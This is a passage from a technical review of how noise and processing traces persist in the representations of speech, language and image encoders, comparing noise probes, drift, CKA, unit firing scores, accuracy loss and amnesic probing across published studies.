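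The evidence for that mechanism is indirect. The probe's recordings contained sounds without speech, so its accuracy doesn't show how much of the trace remains when someone is talking. The researchers also didn't alter the information about the sound in a code and check whether the transcript changed. The two scores could be linked simply because sounds very unlike speech are easy to identify and hide fewer words. Comparisons between recognisers have a similar problem. A Whisper model with 74 million parameters was both more robust and better at identifying sounds than HuBERT X-Large with 964 million, but Whisper's varied training data could have produced both advantages separately.

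The paper's main claim is that a noise-robust recogniser does not need noise-invariant codes, and one robust recogniser with detectable noise in its codes is enough to establish that. Gong and colleagues say their experiments do not show that invariance is useless or that robust recognisers should encode noise. They still consider training for invariance practical when data are scarce or unlabelled, because few groups can afford to train on Whisper's scale.

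### Separating the noise from the speech

In *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR*, Gopal, Anshul and colleagues (2025) worked with recordings that contained both speech and noise. They kept Whisper frozen and inserted trainable layers between its encoder and its decoder, which writes the transcript.

1. A small network compresses Whisper's codes to 25 vectors per second, each with 64 numbers.
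2. The system replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of 1,024 vectors. These entries are the speech tokens.
3. It subtracts the token from the compressed vector. The difference is the residue.
4. Another network turns the tokens back into codes of the kind Whisper's decoder expects, and the decoder transcribes them.
5. A classifier predicts the type of noise from the residue.

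Training pulls the tokens for noisy speech towards the codes of the same speech without noise, and rewards correct transcripts and noise labels.

The classifier identified the noise type in 98.23% of the validation recordings, which had new speakers but the same ten noise types as the training set. Because the system computes the residue from the output of Whisper's frozen encoder, that output must contain information about the noise type even when the recording includes speech. The recordings without speech in *Whisper-AT* could not show this.

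The word error rate on five unfamiliar noise types fell from 13.72% with the original Whisper to 2.47% with the new system. Most of that improvement has little to do with noise, because the error rate on clean versions of the test recordings also fell, from 12.79% to 1.87%. The new layers mainly adapted Whisper to this dataset. A simpler set of trainable layers, which did not separate speech from noise, reached 3.78% on the noisy recordings.

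The same figures show that detectable noise can have little effect on the error rate. On the test set, noise raised the original Whisper's error rate by only 0.9 points. The effect was larger on the validation set, where the rate rose from 2.47% to 6.75%.

Gopal and colleagues did not train a noise probe on the speech tokens, so the tokens may still contain information about the noise. Their result also doesn't show whether the way Whisper transcribes speech depends on the noise. The decoder worked without the residue, but the compressing network received the complete code and could have used the noise type when it chose the tokens.

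### Corrupted words in language models

In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) used a noise probe to investigate where a failure occurs. They studied *diffusion language models*, which start with a fully masked answer and fill in its words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They compared LLaDA with LLaMA-3 and Dream with Qwen2.5, pairing each diffusion model with a conventional model of the same size. They corrupted the prompts in 32 ways, such as swapping letters, deleting words or replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet.

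The probe classifies single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. For each token in a corrupted prompt, logistic regression predicts from the hidden state (the vector representing the token at a given layer) whether that token was corrupted. Across the four models and four test conditions, accuracy at the best of the 17 layers tested ranged from 93.8% to 98.6%. The signal was strongest in the middle-to-late layers of LLaDA, while in Dream it peaked early and collapsed by the final layer.

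The table compares these scores with the effect of noise on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column shows the average loss over all 32 kinds of corruption, as a share of each model's clean accuracy.

| Model | Probe, swapped letters | Probe, deleted words | Clean → noisy accuracy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 94.7% | 96.3% | 62.5% → 43.4% | 31% |
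| LLaMA-3 | 93.8% | 98.4% | 46.0% → 24.5% | 47% |
| Dream (diffusion) | 95.8% | 97.9% | 19.0% → 12.1% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.9% | 98.6% | 82.5% → 56.8% | 32% |

LLaMA-3 loses a far larger share of its accuracy under noise than LLaDA, yet their probe scores differ by at most about two points. Yadav and colleagues point out that the probe therefore can't explain the difference in robustness. A reader couldn't tell from the probe scores alone which model was more fragile.

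They also argue that if the hidden states contain the corruption and the model still fails, the failure is consistent with a bottleneck in decoding, the stage that produces the answer, rather than in encoding the prompt. In the abstract they attribute the fragility entirely to decoding, but in the body they call the probe correlational and leave it to later work to alter hidden states and observe the effect.

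High probe accuracy doesn't show that the encoder has recovered the original word, because detecting that a word is wrong is different from knowing what it should have been. If someone deletes "France" from "What is the capital of France?", a model may represent the gap perfectly and still have no way to recover the country. An encoder could likewise mark "cpaital" as odd without connecting it to "capital". A probe trained to predict the original word from the hidden state would better test whether the encoder represents that word.

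As a second piece of evidence, Yadav and colleagues report trying to repair the prompts by masking suspicious tokens and having the diffusion model fill them in before it answered. None of their five methods reliably helped. On mathematics problems with typing errors, LLaDA scored 49.5% without repair, 50.0% with the best method and 42.5% with one that used a spell-checker. The spell-checker had flagged valid names and variables as mistakes. Yadav and colleagues take these results as a sign that the problem lies in decoding, but the experiment mainly shows that the repairs were poor, because a perfect repair would restore the clean prompt, on which LLaDA scores 62.5%.

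### When the trace of JPEG compression does harm

A detectable trace can also cause errors. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on 47 frozen image encoders to predict properties that people can hardly see in an image, such as the strength of JPEG compression or the type of camera.

Encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, had the clearest traces. With the best of them, a classifier could identify which of six JPEG settings an image had with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. Self-supervised encoders such as DINO, which learn without labels or captions, generally had the weakest traces. To test for the camera's manufacturer, the researchers masked 95% of each photograph so that the classifier could not rely on its subject. The classifier still picked the right manufacturer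 out of nine more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

They then measured how the JPEG setting affected a nearest-neighbour classifier's ability to recognise what the image shows. Accuracy was typically only slightly below normal when all the training images had a different setting from the test image, but it fell sharply for the most sensitive encoders when only the training images of the correct class had a different setting.

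Suppose a test image's code is 1 unit from the code of the nearest right-class image and 1.2 units from that of the nearest wrong-class image when all three images have the same JPEG setting. A different setting moves a code by 1 unit at right angles to these differences. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distances become √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 and √(1.2² + 1²) ≈ 1.56.

| Training images with a different JPEG setting | Distance to right class | Distance to wrong class | Answer |
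|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.20 | Right |
| All | 1.41 | 1.56 | Right |
| Only the wrong class | 1.00 | 1.56 | Right |
| Only the right class | 1.41 | 1.20 | Wrong |

The JPEG setting is equally easy to detect in every row. In the second row it adds to both distances without changing which is smaller, while in the last it adds only to the distance to the right class. A nearest-neighbour classifier is especially vulnerable to this because it can't give any number in the code a weight of zero.

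Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement in the last row is extreme, but they found a realistic version of it with cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with another digital camera, usually an older one. Given one photograph of a pair, an encoder had to find the other among many distractors. Some encoders succeeded almost every time when the distractors came from a different type of camera from the query. When the distractors came from the same type, success could fall below 85%, because the distractors then shared a camera type with the query and the correct match did not.

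### Training that makes the trace useful

In a follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of these traces. They suspected that image properties correlate with subjects in the training data. For example, photographs of football are usually taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so a network can use focal length as a clue to the subject.

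To test this, they defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They compressed each training image with its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise with a random setting. For networks trained at p = 0, probe accuracy in identifying the setting was close to chance. As p rose, probe accuracy rose too, and the JPEG setting interfered more with recognising the subject. At high values of p, the networks became less accurate on the original test images but more accurate on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images. These networks used the compression setting to predict the class, which helped only when the test images followed that rule.

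In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, JPEG settings became easier to predict up to the third of five blocks and harder after that. When the training data contained strong correlations, they kept getting easier to predict through the last block. The ordinary network apparently computes a trace of these settings and then discards much of it, so a high score in an early layer is weak evidence of how much of the trace reaches the output.

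Probe accuracy and harm rose together in the JPEG experiment, but not in an experiment on camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs, in which the association between camera settings and topics was weak, natural or strong. Camera settings consistently interfered with recognition most after training on the strong set, and tended to interfere least after training on the weak one. The probe results were "less conclusive", so the researchers treat interference as the more important measure.

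One method for removing the traces adds a linear layer to a finished encoder and trains it against a classifier that predicts the JPEG setting. This reduced the probe's accuracy and the interference. It also often improved accuracy on unusual images such as sketches, mostly for the encoders that had been most sensitive, but it sometimes made less sensitive encoders, such as DINOv2, slightly worse. Another method trains the network on images that have been recoloured, blurred or converted to greyscale. For one network, this raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0% and on standard corrupted images from 44.2% to 45.0%. Such training can also improve a network in other ways, so the weaker traces may not account for all of the gains.

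The same traces can be useful for another task. AI-generated and real images often differ in fine pixel-level detail, and the networks trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at telling them apart.

### Corrupted images with corrupted neighbours

DINO was among the encoders with the weakest traces of mild processing, but heavy noise can dominate its codes too. *Robust Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, 2026) studies how to sort unlabelled images into classes, some with labelled examples and others new. Wang added strong Gaussian noise to a quarter of a pool of small photographs. In the frozen DINO encoder's codes, every noisy image from a new class had another noisy image as its nearest neighbour. If noise had no effect on the codes, this would happen about 25% of the time.

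SimGCD, a standard method, groups images by the similarity of their codes, and it failed almost completely on the noisy ones. None of the noisy images from new classes were placed in the group with most of their class's clean images. Wang's method, Robust-GCD, estimates what kind of corruption is in the pool and applies it to the labelled images. It then trains on these noisy copies with their correct labels, and later does the same with the images it most confidently assigns to new classes, using its guesses as labels.

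| Images | SimGCD accuracy | Robust-GCD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes, clean | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| Known classes, noisy | 2.6% | 58.5% |
| New classes, clean | 48.5% | 65.8% |
| New classes, noisy | 8.2% | 36.8% |

Both methods start from the same DINO encoder and retrain only its last block. The frozen earlier blocks must therefore have preserved enough information to classify many of the noisy images, but SimGCD did not use it. Most of the improvement came from the labels. Adding noisy copies without labels raised accuracy on noisy images of known classes from 2.6% to 28.7%, and adding labelled copies raised it to 61.0%.

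Robust-GCD also penalizes noisy codes that lie too far from their clean counterparts. Overall accuracy was 69.7% with the penalty and 69.9% without it. By the end of training, almost all pairs were close enough to avoid the penalty, so this result doesn't show that closeness is unimportant. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 2.6% and 58.5% is too large to be due to chance.

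### Which directions the task head uses

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) reported the earliest of these results in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*. They trained a linear SVM to tell positive from negative reviews of one type of Amazon product, such as books, and tested it on reviews of another, such as kitchen appliances. The average error was 24.3% when the SVM used raw word features and 16.7% when it used the codes of a denoising autoencoder trained on reviews of all four product types.

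The theory of Ben-David and colleagues links a small distance between two domains to good transfer, which suggests that product types should be harder to tell apart in the better codes. Instead, the proxy A-distance went up, so they were easier to tell apart. This doesn't contradict the theory, which gives an upper limit on the error. A larger distance raises that limit, but the actual error can still fall.

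Glorot and colleagues suggested that the autoencoder had separated information about the product from information about the reviewer's opinion. To check, they trained SVMs with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, so that each SVM uses only a few features. Six of their tasks were to distinguish two product types, and five were to recognise opinions. The SVMs used many of the same features for both kinds of task when trained on the raw words, but far fewer when trained on the autoencoder's codes. With the codes, the opinion classifier could therefore largely ignore the features that made the product types easy to recognise. Product types are not noise, and this kind of penalty selects somewhat arbitrarily among features that carry similar information, but the check goes beyond a probe score because it also shows which features the *task* classifier uses.

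For a linear task head, the condition for harm is exact. Suppose the head gives each class k the score wₖ·z + bₖ and answers with the highest-scoring class. If noise adds a vector δ to the code z, the lead of the right class k over another class j changes by

(wₖ − wⱼ)·δ

and the answer becomes wrong only if this turns one of the leads negative. A shift at right angles to every difference wₖ − wⱼ changes no answers, however large it is. With ten digits, these differences span at most nine dimensions. A code of 100 numbers therefore has at least 91 dimensions in which noise can move it without affecting the head, and a noise probe can use all of them. For a non-linear head, the same rule holds approximately for small shifts, with the gradient of the lead in place of wₖ − wⱼ.

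The Gaussian clouds from earlier, with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 4 apart, allow a probe 98% accuracy whichever way the noisy cloud has moved. If it has moved at right angles to the directions the head uses, the noise does not reduce the head's accuracy. If it has moved straight along wⱼ − wₖ, and that vector has length 1, the head misclassifies every image of class k with a lead of less than 4 over class j.

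Training determines which directions a head uses, and training on clean data alone may leave it sensitive to noise. In the example with the extra number, that number is 0 for every clean image. The gradient for its weight is the error multiplied by the number, so it is also 0, and the weight stays at its random starting value. The first noisy image then adds that random weight to each class's score. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights during training, would remove this random weight. Training on noisy images with correct labels would also remove it, if the noise is equally common in every class. If the noise is more common in some classes, the head learns to treat it as evidence for them, as happened with the JPEG settings and with the emotional speech of Amiri and colleagues.

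An experimenter who has the task head can test for fragility directly by measuring how much the margins between its class scores change between the clean and noisy codes of real inputs. They can also erase the difference between the mean clean and mean noisy codes, as LEACE does, and check whether accuracy on noisy inputs improves. If it does, the noise trace was reducing accuracy. If accuracy falls, the head may have been using the trace to correct for the noise, or the edit may have removed task information in the same direction. Neither test is possible for an encoder whose users will add their own heads later. Some of those users will run nearest-neighbour searches on the codes, where a strong noise trace is a reason for concern even if it has not affected any head tested so far.

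## Other measures of invariance and what each one detects

Researchers can also measure how noise affects a network's representations without training a probe. They can measure how far each representation moves, compare the arrangement of the clean representations with that of the noisy ones, count how often single units keep responding, or check how much accuracy the model loses. Several of these measures use information about which noisy representation came from which clean input, which a noise probe does not use. They often give different results from the probe and from each other.

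### Drift

*Drift* is the distance between an input's clean code and the code of its noisy copy, usually averaged over many inputs. It comes in two versions:

Euclidean drift = ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖

cosine drift = 1 − f(x)·f(x̃) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x̃)‖)

If the Euclidean drift is zero for every input, the encoder has exact pairwise invariance. But scaling down all the codes also reduces the drift, even though it doesn't change the best possible probe accuracy. Cosine drift does not depend on scale, but it is zero whenever the clean and noisy codes point in the same direction, even if the noisy code is ten times as long.

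Liang, Huang and Lipton (2018), in *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition*, trained a speech recogniser to reduce both kinds of drift, for exactly these reasons. For each clean recording x they made a noisy copy x̃ and minimised

L(x) + α L(x̃) + γ ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − λ cos(f(x), f(x̃))

where L is the ordinary recognition loss and α, γ and λ are weights. The table gives the share of characters the recogniser got wrong. The noise and the competing speech were at 6 dB, which means that the main speech was about four times as powerful.

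| Training | Clean speech | Familiar noise | Competing speech | Room echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech only | 6.5% | 27.8% | 91.5% | 24.1% |
| Noisy copies added | 6.4% | 10.8% | 32.0% | 21.0% |
| Noisy copies + adversary | 6.5% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 28.3% |
| Noisy copies + penalty on final outputs | 5.1% | 8.7% | 33.0% | 47.6% |
| Noisy copies + drift penalty | 3.3% | 5.7% | 14.1% | 13.8% |

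The drift penalty in the last row covers the encoder's output and every later layer. It halved the errors on clean speech too, so part of the gain is unrelated to noise. Still, familiar noise added 2.4 points of error with the penalty, compared with 4.4 with noisy copies alone. Using the adversary, a clean-or-noisy classifier like the one described earlier, gave worse results under noise than noisy copies alone.

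When Liang and colleagues penalised drift only at the encoder's output, the clean and noisy codes moved apart again in the later layers. Drift did not reach zero in any version. They did not train a noise probe, which could easily detect even a small remaining drift if it always has the same direction.

### Drift and damage in eight speech encoders

Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, tested whether larger drift goes with greater damage to task performance. They froze eight speech encoders (two versions of HuBERT, three of WavLM, one of wav2vec 2.0 and two of Whisper) and trained task heads on clean audio for four tasks: recognising a speaker's intent, recognising emotion, verifying the speaker's identity, and transcribing speech. To measure drift, they averaged the last layer's vectors over time and took the cosine distance between the averages for clean and noisy audio.

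They added white noise and six recorded sounds, such as church bells, a hand saw and a ticking clock. In the first experiment, each sound ran through the whole recording. They ranked the seven sounds by drift and by damage, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation, averaged over the four tasks, was 0.81 when the speech was 100 times as powerful as the sound (20 dB), 0.86 at 10 dB and 0.88 at 0 dB. The share of time a sound was active, a much simpler predictor, reached only 0.65 to 0.70. Seven sounds is a small sample, but the results suggest that drift is a decent guide to which sounds do harm.

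In the second experiment, they added the same sounds either only during speech or only in the pauses. At 30 dB, sounds in the pauses produced the larger drift for nearly every combination of sound and encoder, yet sounds during speech usually did more damage to three of the four tasks. At 20 dB, sounds that were active most of the time raised the word error rate by 5.6 points when they overlapped the speech and by 0.5 points in the pauses. For emotion recognition, the fourth task, sounds during speech did more damage in only 28 of 49 combinations. At 40 dB and quieter, neither placement worsened results by as much as one point on average, though the drift already differed between the two. At some louder levels, sounds during speech produced both the larger drift and the greater loss.

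Averaging over time helps explain the mismatch. A pause counts as much towards the average as an equally long stretch of speech, and a sound stands out more against near-silence. When Kovalev and Manocha measured each sound against the background in its own part of the recording, the gap in drift shrank. But leaving the pauses out of the average would not remove their effect, because these encoders carry information across time. Even for stretches of speech whose local input contained no added sound, the drift was typically 28% of the drift over the full recording.

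Kovalev and Manocha also give a more general explanation, which is the earlier point that a change in the code perpendicular to a linear task head's weights leaves the score unchanged, however large the drift. For example, suppose the score is the first number of the code minus 0.5, and a positive score means "yes". If noise moves the code from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the cosine drift is 0.29 but the score stays at 0.5. If noise moves it from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0), the cosine drift is zero but the answer changes to "no". They did not measure how the changes in their encoders line up with the heads' weights, so the argument shows only how the mismatch could arise.

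Drift is also hard to compare between encoders. In the wav2vec 2.0 model it was about a thousand times smaller than in the others, and the researchers left that model out of their drift results. For the other models, they compared drift with the difference between repeated takes of the same actor saying the same sentence. Steady sounds in the pauses moved the codes of the HuBERT and WavLM models as much as a repeated take did, even when the sounds were 24 to 34 dB below the recording's own estimated background noise, which means they had hundreds of times less power.

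### Drift in road scenes

Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, studied a case in which the weights of the head are known. CLIP, which gives images and captions comparable codes, can rate how dangerous a road scene looks. The hazard score is the image's similarity to the best-matching dangerous caption ("a cyclist in the lane") minus its similarity to the best-matching safe one ("a clear road with no obstacles"). As long as noise does not change which two captions match best, the score is linear in the image's code, and

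change in score ≤ ‖difference between the two captions' codes‖ × drift

Small drift therefore limits the damage, but large drift does not necessarily cause damage. In 2,000 road scenes, the largest score changes were about 0.05 to 0.07 times the drift, estimated by eye from a plot, while the formula allows 0.7 to 1.1 times. Most of the drift was apparently perpendicular to the direction that affects the score, as the argument about linear heads suggests.

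The rank correlation between drift and the change in score was 0.71 for JPEG compression but 0.27 when something blocked part of the view. Motion blur changed the verdict (dangerous or safe) in 24.2% of cases, and JPEG compression in 10.8%, although compression moved the codes substantially. Richards had no correct labels for the scenes, so a changed verdict is not necessarily an error. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) likewise reports that models that answer questions about images may give the same answer even when their codes move a long way.

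### Centred kernel alignment

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the arrangement of two sets of codes. Put the clean codes of n inputs in the rows of a matrix X and the noisy codes of the same inputs, in the same order, in the rows of Y. Subtract from each column its own average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is the linear version. It equals 1 if any two inputs have the same similarity (inner product) in both sets, up to a common scale, and 0 if the two sets of codes are uncorrelated.

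*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced CKA for comparing different networks. Unit 5 of one network has no particular relation to unit 5 of another, so CKA was designed to stay the same when all the codes are rotated, reflected or rescaled. When comparing clean and noisy codes from one frozen encoder, unit 5 is the same unit in both sets, and the task head relies on that. If noise reverses the sign of every code, CKA is still 1, but a linear head without a constant term gives the opposite score for every input.

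CKA also can't detect a constant shift, because it subtracts the averages. If noise adds the same vector to every code, CKA is 1 however large the vector is, even though a linear probe could tell clean codes from noisy ones every time.

CKA also responds mainly to the directions in which codes vary most. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted the directions of least variance from the last layer of BERT until CKA showed a greater difference than it does between two BERTs trained from different random starts. This took 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a sentence's sentiment from the codes had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. CKA can also show a difference when the useful part of the codes has not changed. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in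 recurrent neural networks* (2025) proves that adding strong irrelevant noise to otherwise identical codes can lower CKA.

Amar, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models*, applied CKA layer by layer to three networks that remove noise from speech. They mixed 824 recordings with 18 kinds of noise at 41 levels, and fitted a line to each layer:

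CKA = α + β × (signal-to-noise ratio in dB)

Here α is the similarity to the clean codes when speech and noise have equal power, and β is the layer's sensitivity to the noise level. In the MUSE network, α fell from 0.99 in the first layer to 0.25 at the start of the last block. Sensitivity also rose with depth in a second network, MP-SENet. It fell with depth in a third, Demucs, whose most stable layer was the narrow one in the middle.

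An untrained MUSE with random weights kept CKA at 0.98 or above in every layer and at every noise level, even though it cannot clean up speech, so a high α does not show that a layer is good. Training made the later layers less stable, as one would expect if the network does something similar to the classical formula for suppressing noise. That formula multiplies each frequency by ξ/(1 + ξ), where ξ is the ratio of speech power to noise power. The factor is 0.9 if ξ is 9 and 0.5 if ξ is 1, so the network would have to behave differently at different noise levels. Amar and colleagues also checked whether CKA predicts the quality of the output at a fixed noise level. The answer was unclear with only four speakers, and they warn against using CKA that way.

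*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 frozen encoders on satellite images with simulated clouds and other corruptions. As measured by CKA, the representations of encoders trained on satellite or aerial images changed less than those of encoders trained on ordinary photographs, but they lost just as much information about the task.

### Firing rates of single units

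Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, measured one unit at a time. They count a unit as *firing* if its value exceeds a threshold, or falls below one if low values are its signal. They set the threshold so that the unit fires for 1% of random inputs. This is the global rate G. They then take the inputs that activate the unit most, alter them, and record the share L of altered versions for which it still fires. The score is

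S = L / G

If a unit still fires for 80% of the altered inputs, S is 0.8/0.01 = 80, and the maximum is 100. A unit that responds to everything has L = 1 and G = 1, so dividing by G gives it a score of only 1. Some units repeat one value so often that no threshold can give a rate of 1%, so their threshold gives a somewhat higher rate.

A network's score is the average over its highest-scoring units, for example the top 20%. The rest are left out because a useful code might keep the object's identity in some units and its position in others, and the position units should not count against it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested shifts and rotations, using striped patterns and video. Depth improved the scores of stacked autoencoders only modestly. In a network built to tolerate small shifts, the score for rotation in three dimensions rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second.

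The same test works for noise if noisy copies replace the rotated images, but it will miss much that a probe can find. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 768 units would hardly affect any unit's firing, but a probe that adds up the shifts could reach 92% accuracy, as calculated earlier. Because the test leaves out the worst units, it also excludes any unit that records the noise itself. And it only follows inputs that already activate a unit. Suppose a unit fires for 1% of clean images and noise switches it on for all of them. If the random inputs are all clean, the unit gets the full score of 100, although it no longer distinguishes between images under noise.

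### The fall in task accuracy

The most direct measure is the drop in accuracy from clean to noisy inputs. It covers only one task head and is zero for a model that was already guessing on clean inputs. It also doesn't distinguish between types of error. In the road scenes, most corruptions mainly made CLIP miss hazards, but blocking part of the view mainly caused false alarms (15.3% of cases, against 2.5% missed).

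Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, the satellite models' average accuracy fell to 15%, but they remained so confident that a rule for discarding doubtful predictions discarded almost none. Lehmann and colleagues also found that accuracy on clean images is a poor substitute for a test with noise, since by the third severity level the encoders' ranking on clean images did little to predict their ranking on corrupted ones.

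### Removing what the probe found

None of these measures shows whether a model *uses* the trace that a probe detects. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests this by removing the trace and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the code.
2. Project the codes onto the space at right angles to the directions the classifier uses.
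3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until none beats the rule of always guessing the commonest class.
4. Pass the edited codes to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy on the task.
5. As a control, remove the same number of random directions instead.

A second control gives the model the correct value of the property again, retrains the later layers and checks whether accuracy recovers. The table shows results for BERT on word prediction, where its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

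| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, ...) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to how much harm removing the property did.

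The first row shows a weakness of the method, which can do damage simply by removing many directions. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from a code of 768 numbers, and removing 738 random ones was nearly as destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties, and for two of them the random removal did more damage than the targeted one. They then tried methods that remove only about one direction per class. When they removed grammatical relations with LEACE, the erasure method described earlier, word accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for the random control. The model does use grammatical relations, but most of the original drop in accuracy came from deleting nearly the whole code.

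Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a classifier such as an SVM can give weight to a task feature even when the property's own features already allow 100% accuracy. This can happen when the task feature correlates with the property among the examples nearest the boundary, because using it widens the margin. Removing the classifier's direction then damages the task feature, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model was using the property.

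Noise experiments are less affected by both problems. The clean-or-noisy label has two values, so LEACE removes a single direction. If every image appears once clean and once noisy, an image's class doesn't help predict that label. These methods still remove only what a linear classifier can find, and they have nothing to remove when the probe is at chance.

### Three encoders, every measure

Three encoders from the preceding sections serve as examples here, and the task is to tell 3s from 8s, which appear in equal numbers. The constant encoder gives every image the code 1. The bit-flip encoder gives clean 3s the code −1 and clean 8s the code 1, and noise reverses the sign. The extra-coordinate encoder gives 3s the number −1 and 8s the number 1, with or without noise, and adds a second number that is 0 for clean images and 1 for noisy ones. The task head uses only the first number.

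| Measure | Constant encoder | Bit flip | Extra coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise probe, best possible | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Noise probe within each class | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Euclidean drift | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cosine drift | 0 | 2 | 0.29 |
| CKA | undefined (0/0) | 1 | 1 |
| Firing score of the best unit | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Task accuracy, clean → noisy | 50% → 50% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Fall in task accuracy | 0 points | 100 points | 0 points |
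| Effect of removing the probe's direction | Nothing to remove | Nothing to remove | None |

CKA has a perfect score of 1 both for the encoder that noise ruins and for the one it does not affect. MMD with a Gaussian kernel would be zero for the first two encoders and positive for the third, the same pattern as in the first row. The last two encoders have different drift values only because of the numbers chosen. If the extra coordinate were 2 for noisy images, both Euclidean drifts would be 2.

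Accuracy on noisy images is enough to tell the three apart, since it is 50% for the constant encoder, 0% for the bit flip and 100% for the extra coordinate. The firing score also separates them. Without a task head, the probe and drift together distinguish them. Both are at their minimum for the constant encoder, only drift is above its minimum for the bit flip, and both are above their minimum for the extra coordinate.

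No single measure distinguishes all the encoders once a fourth is added, which outputs only the bit and is unaffected by noise. Its accuracy and firing score match those of the encoder with the extra coordinate, and its probe accuracy and drift match those of the constant encoder. Accuracy on noisy images and drift together distinguish all four. They also identify a fifth encoder, in which noise replaces the bit with a coin toss. Like the constant encoder, it has 50% accuracy on noisy images and 50% probe accuracy, but its drift is not zero.
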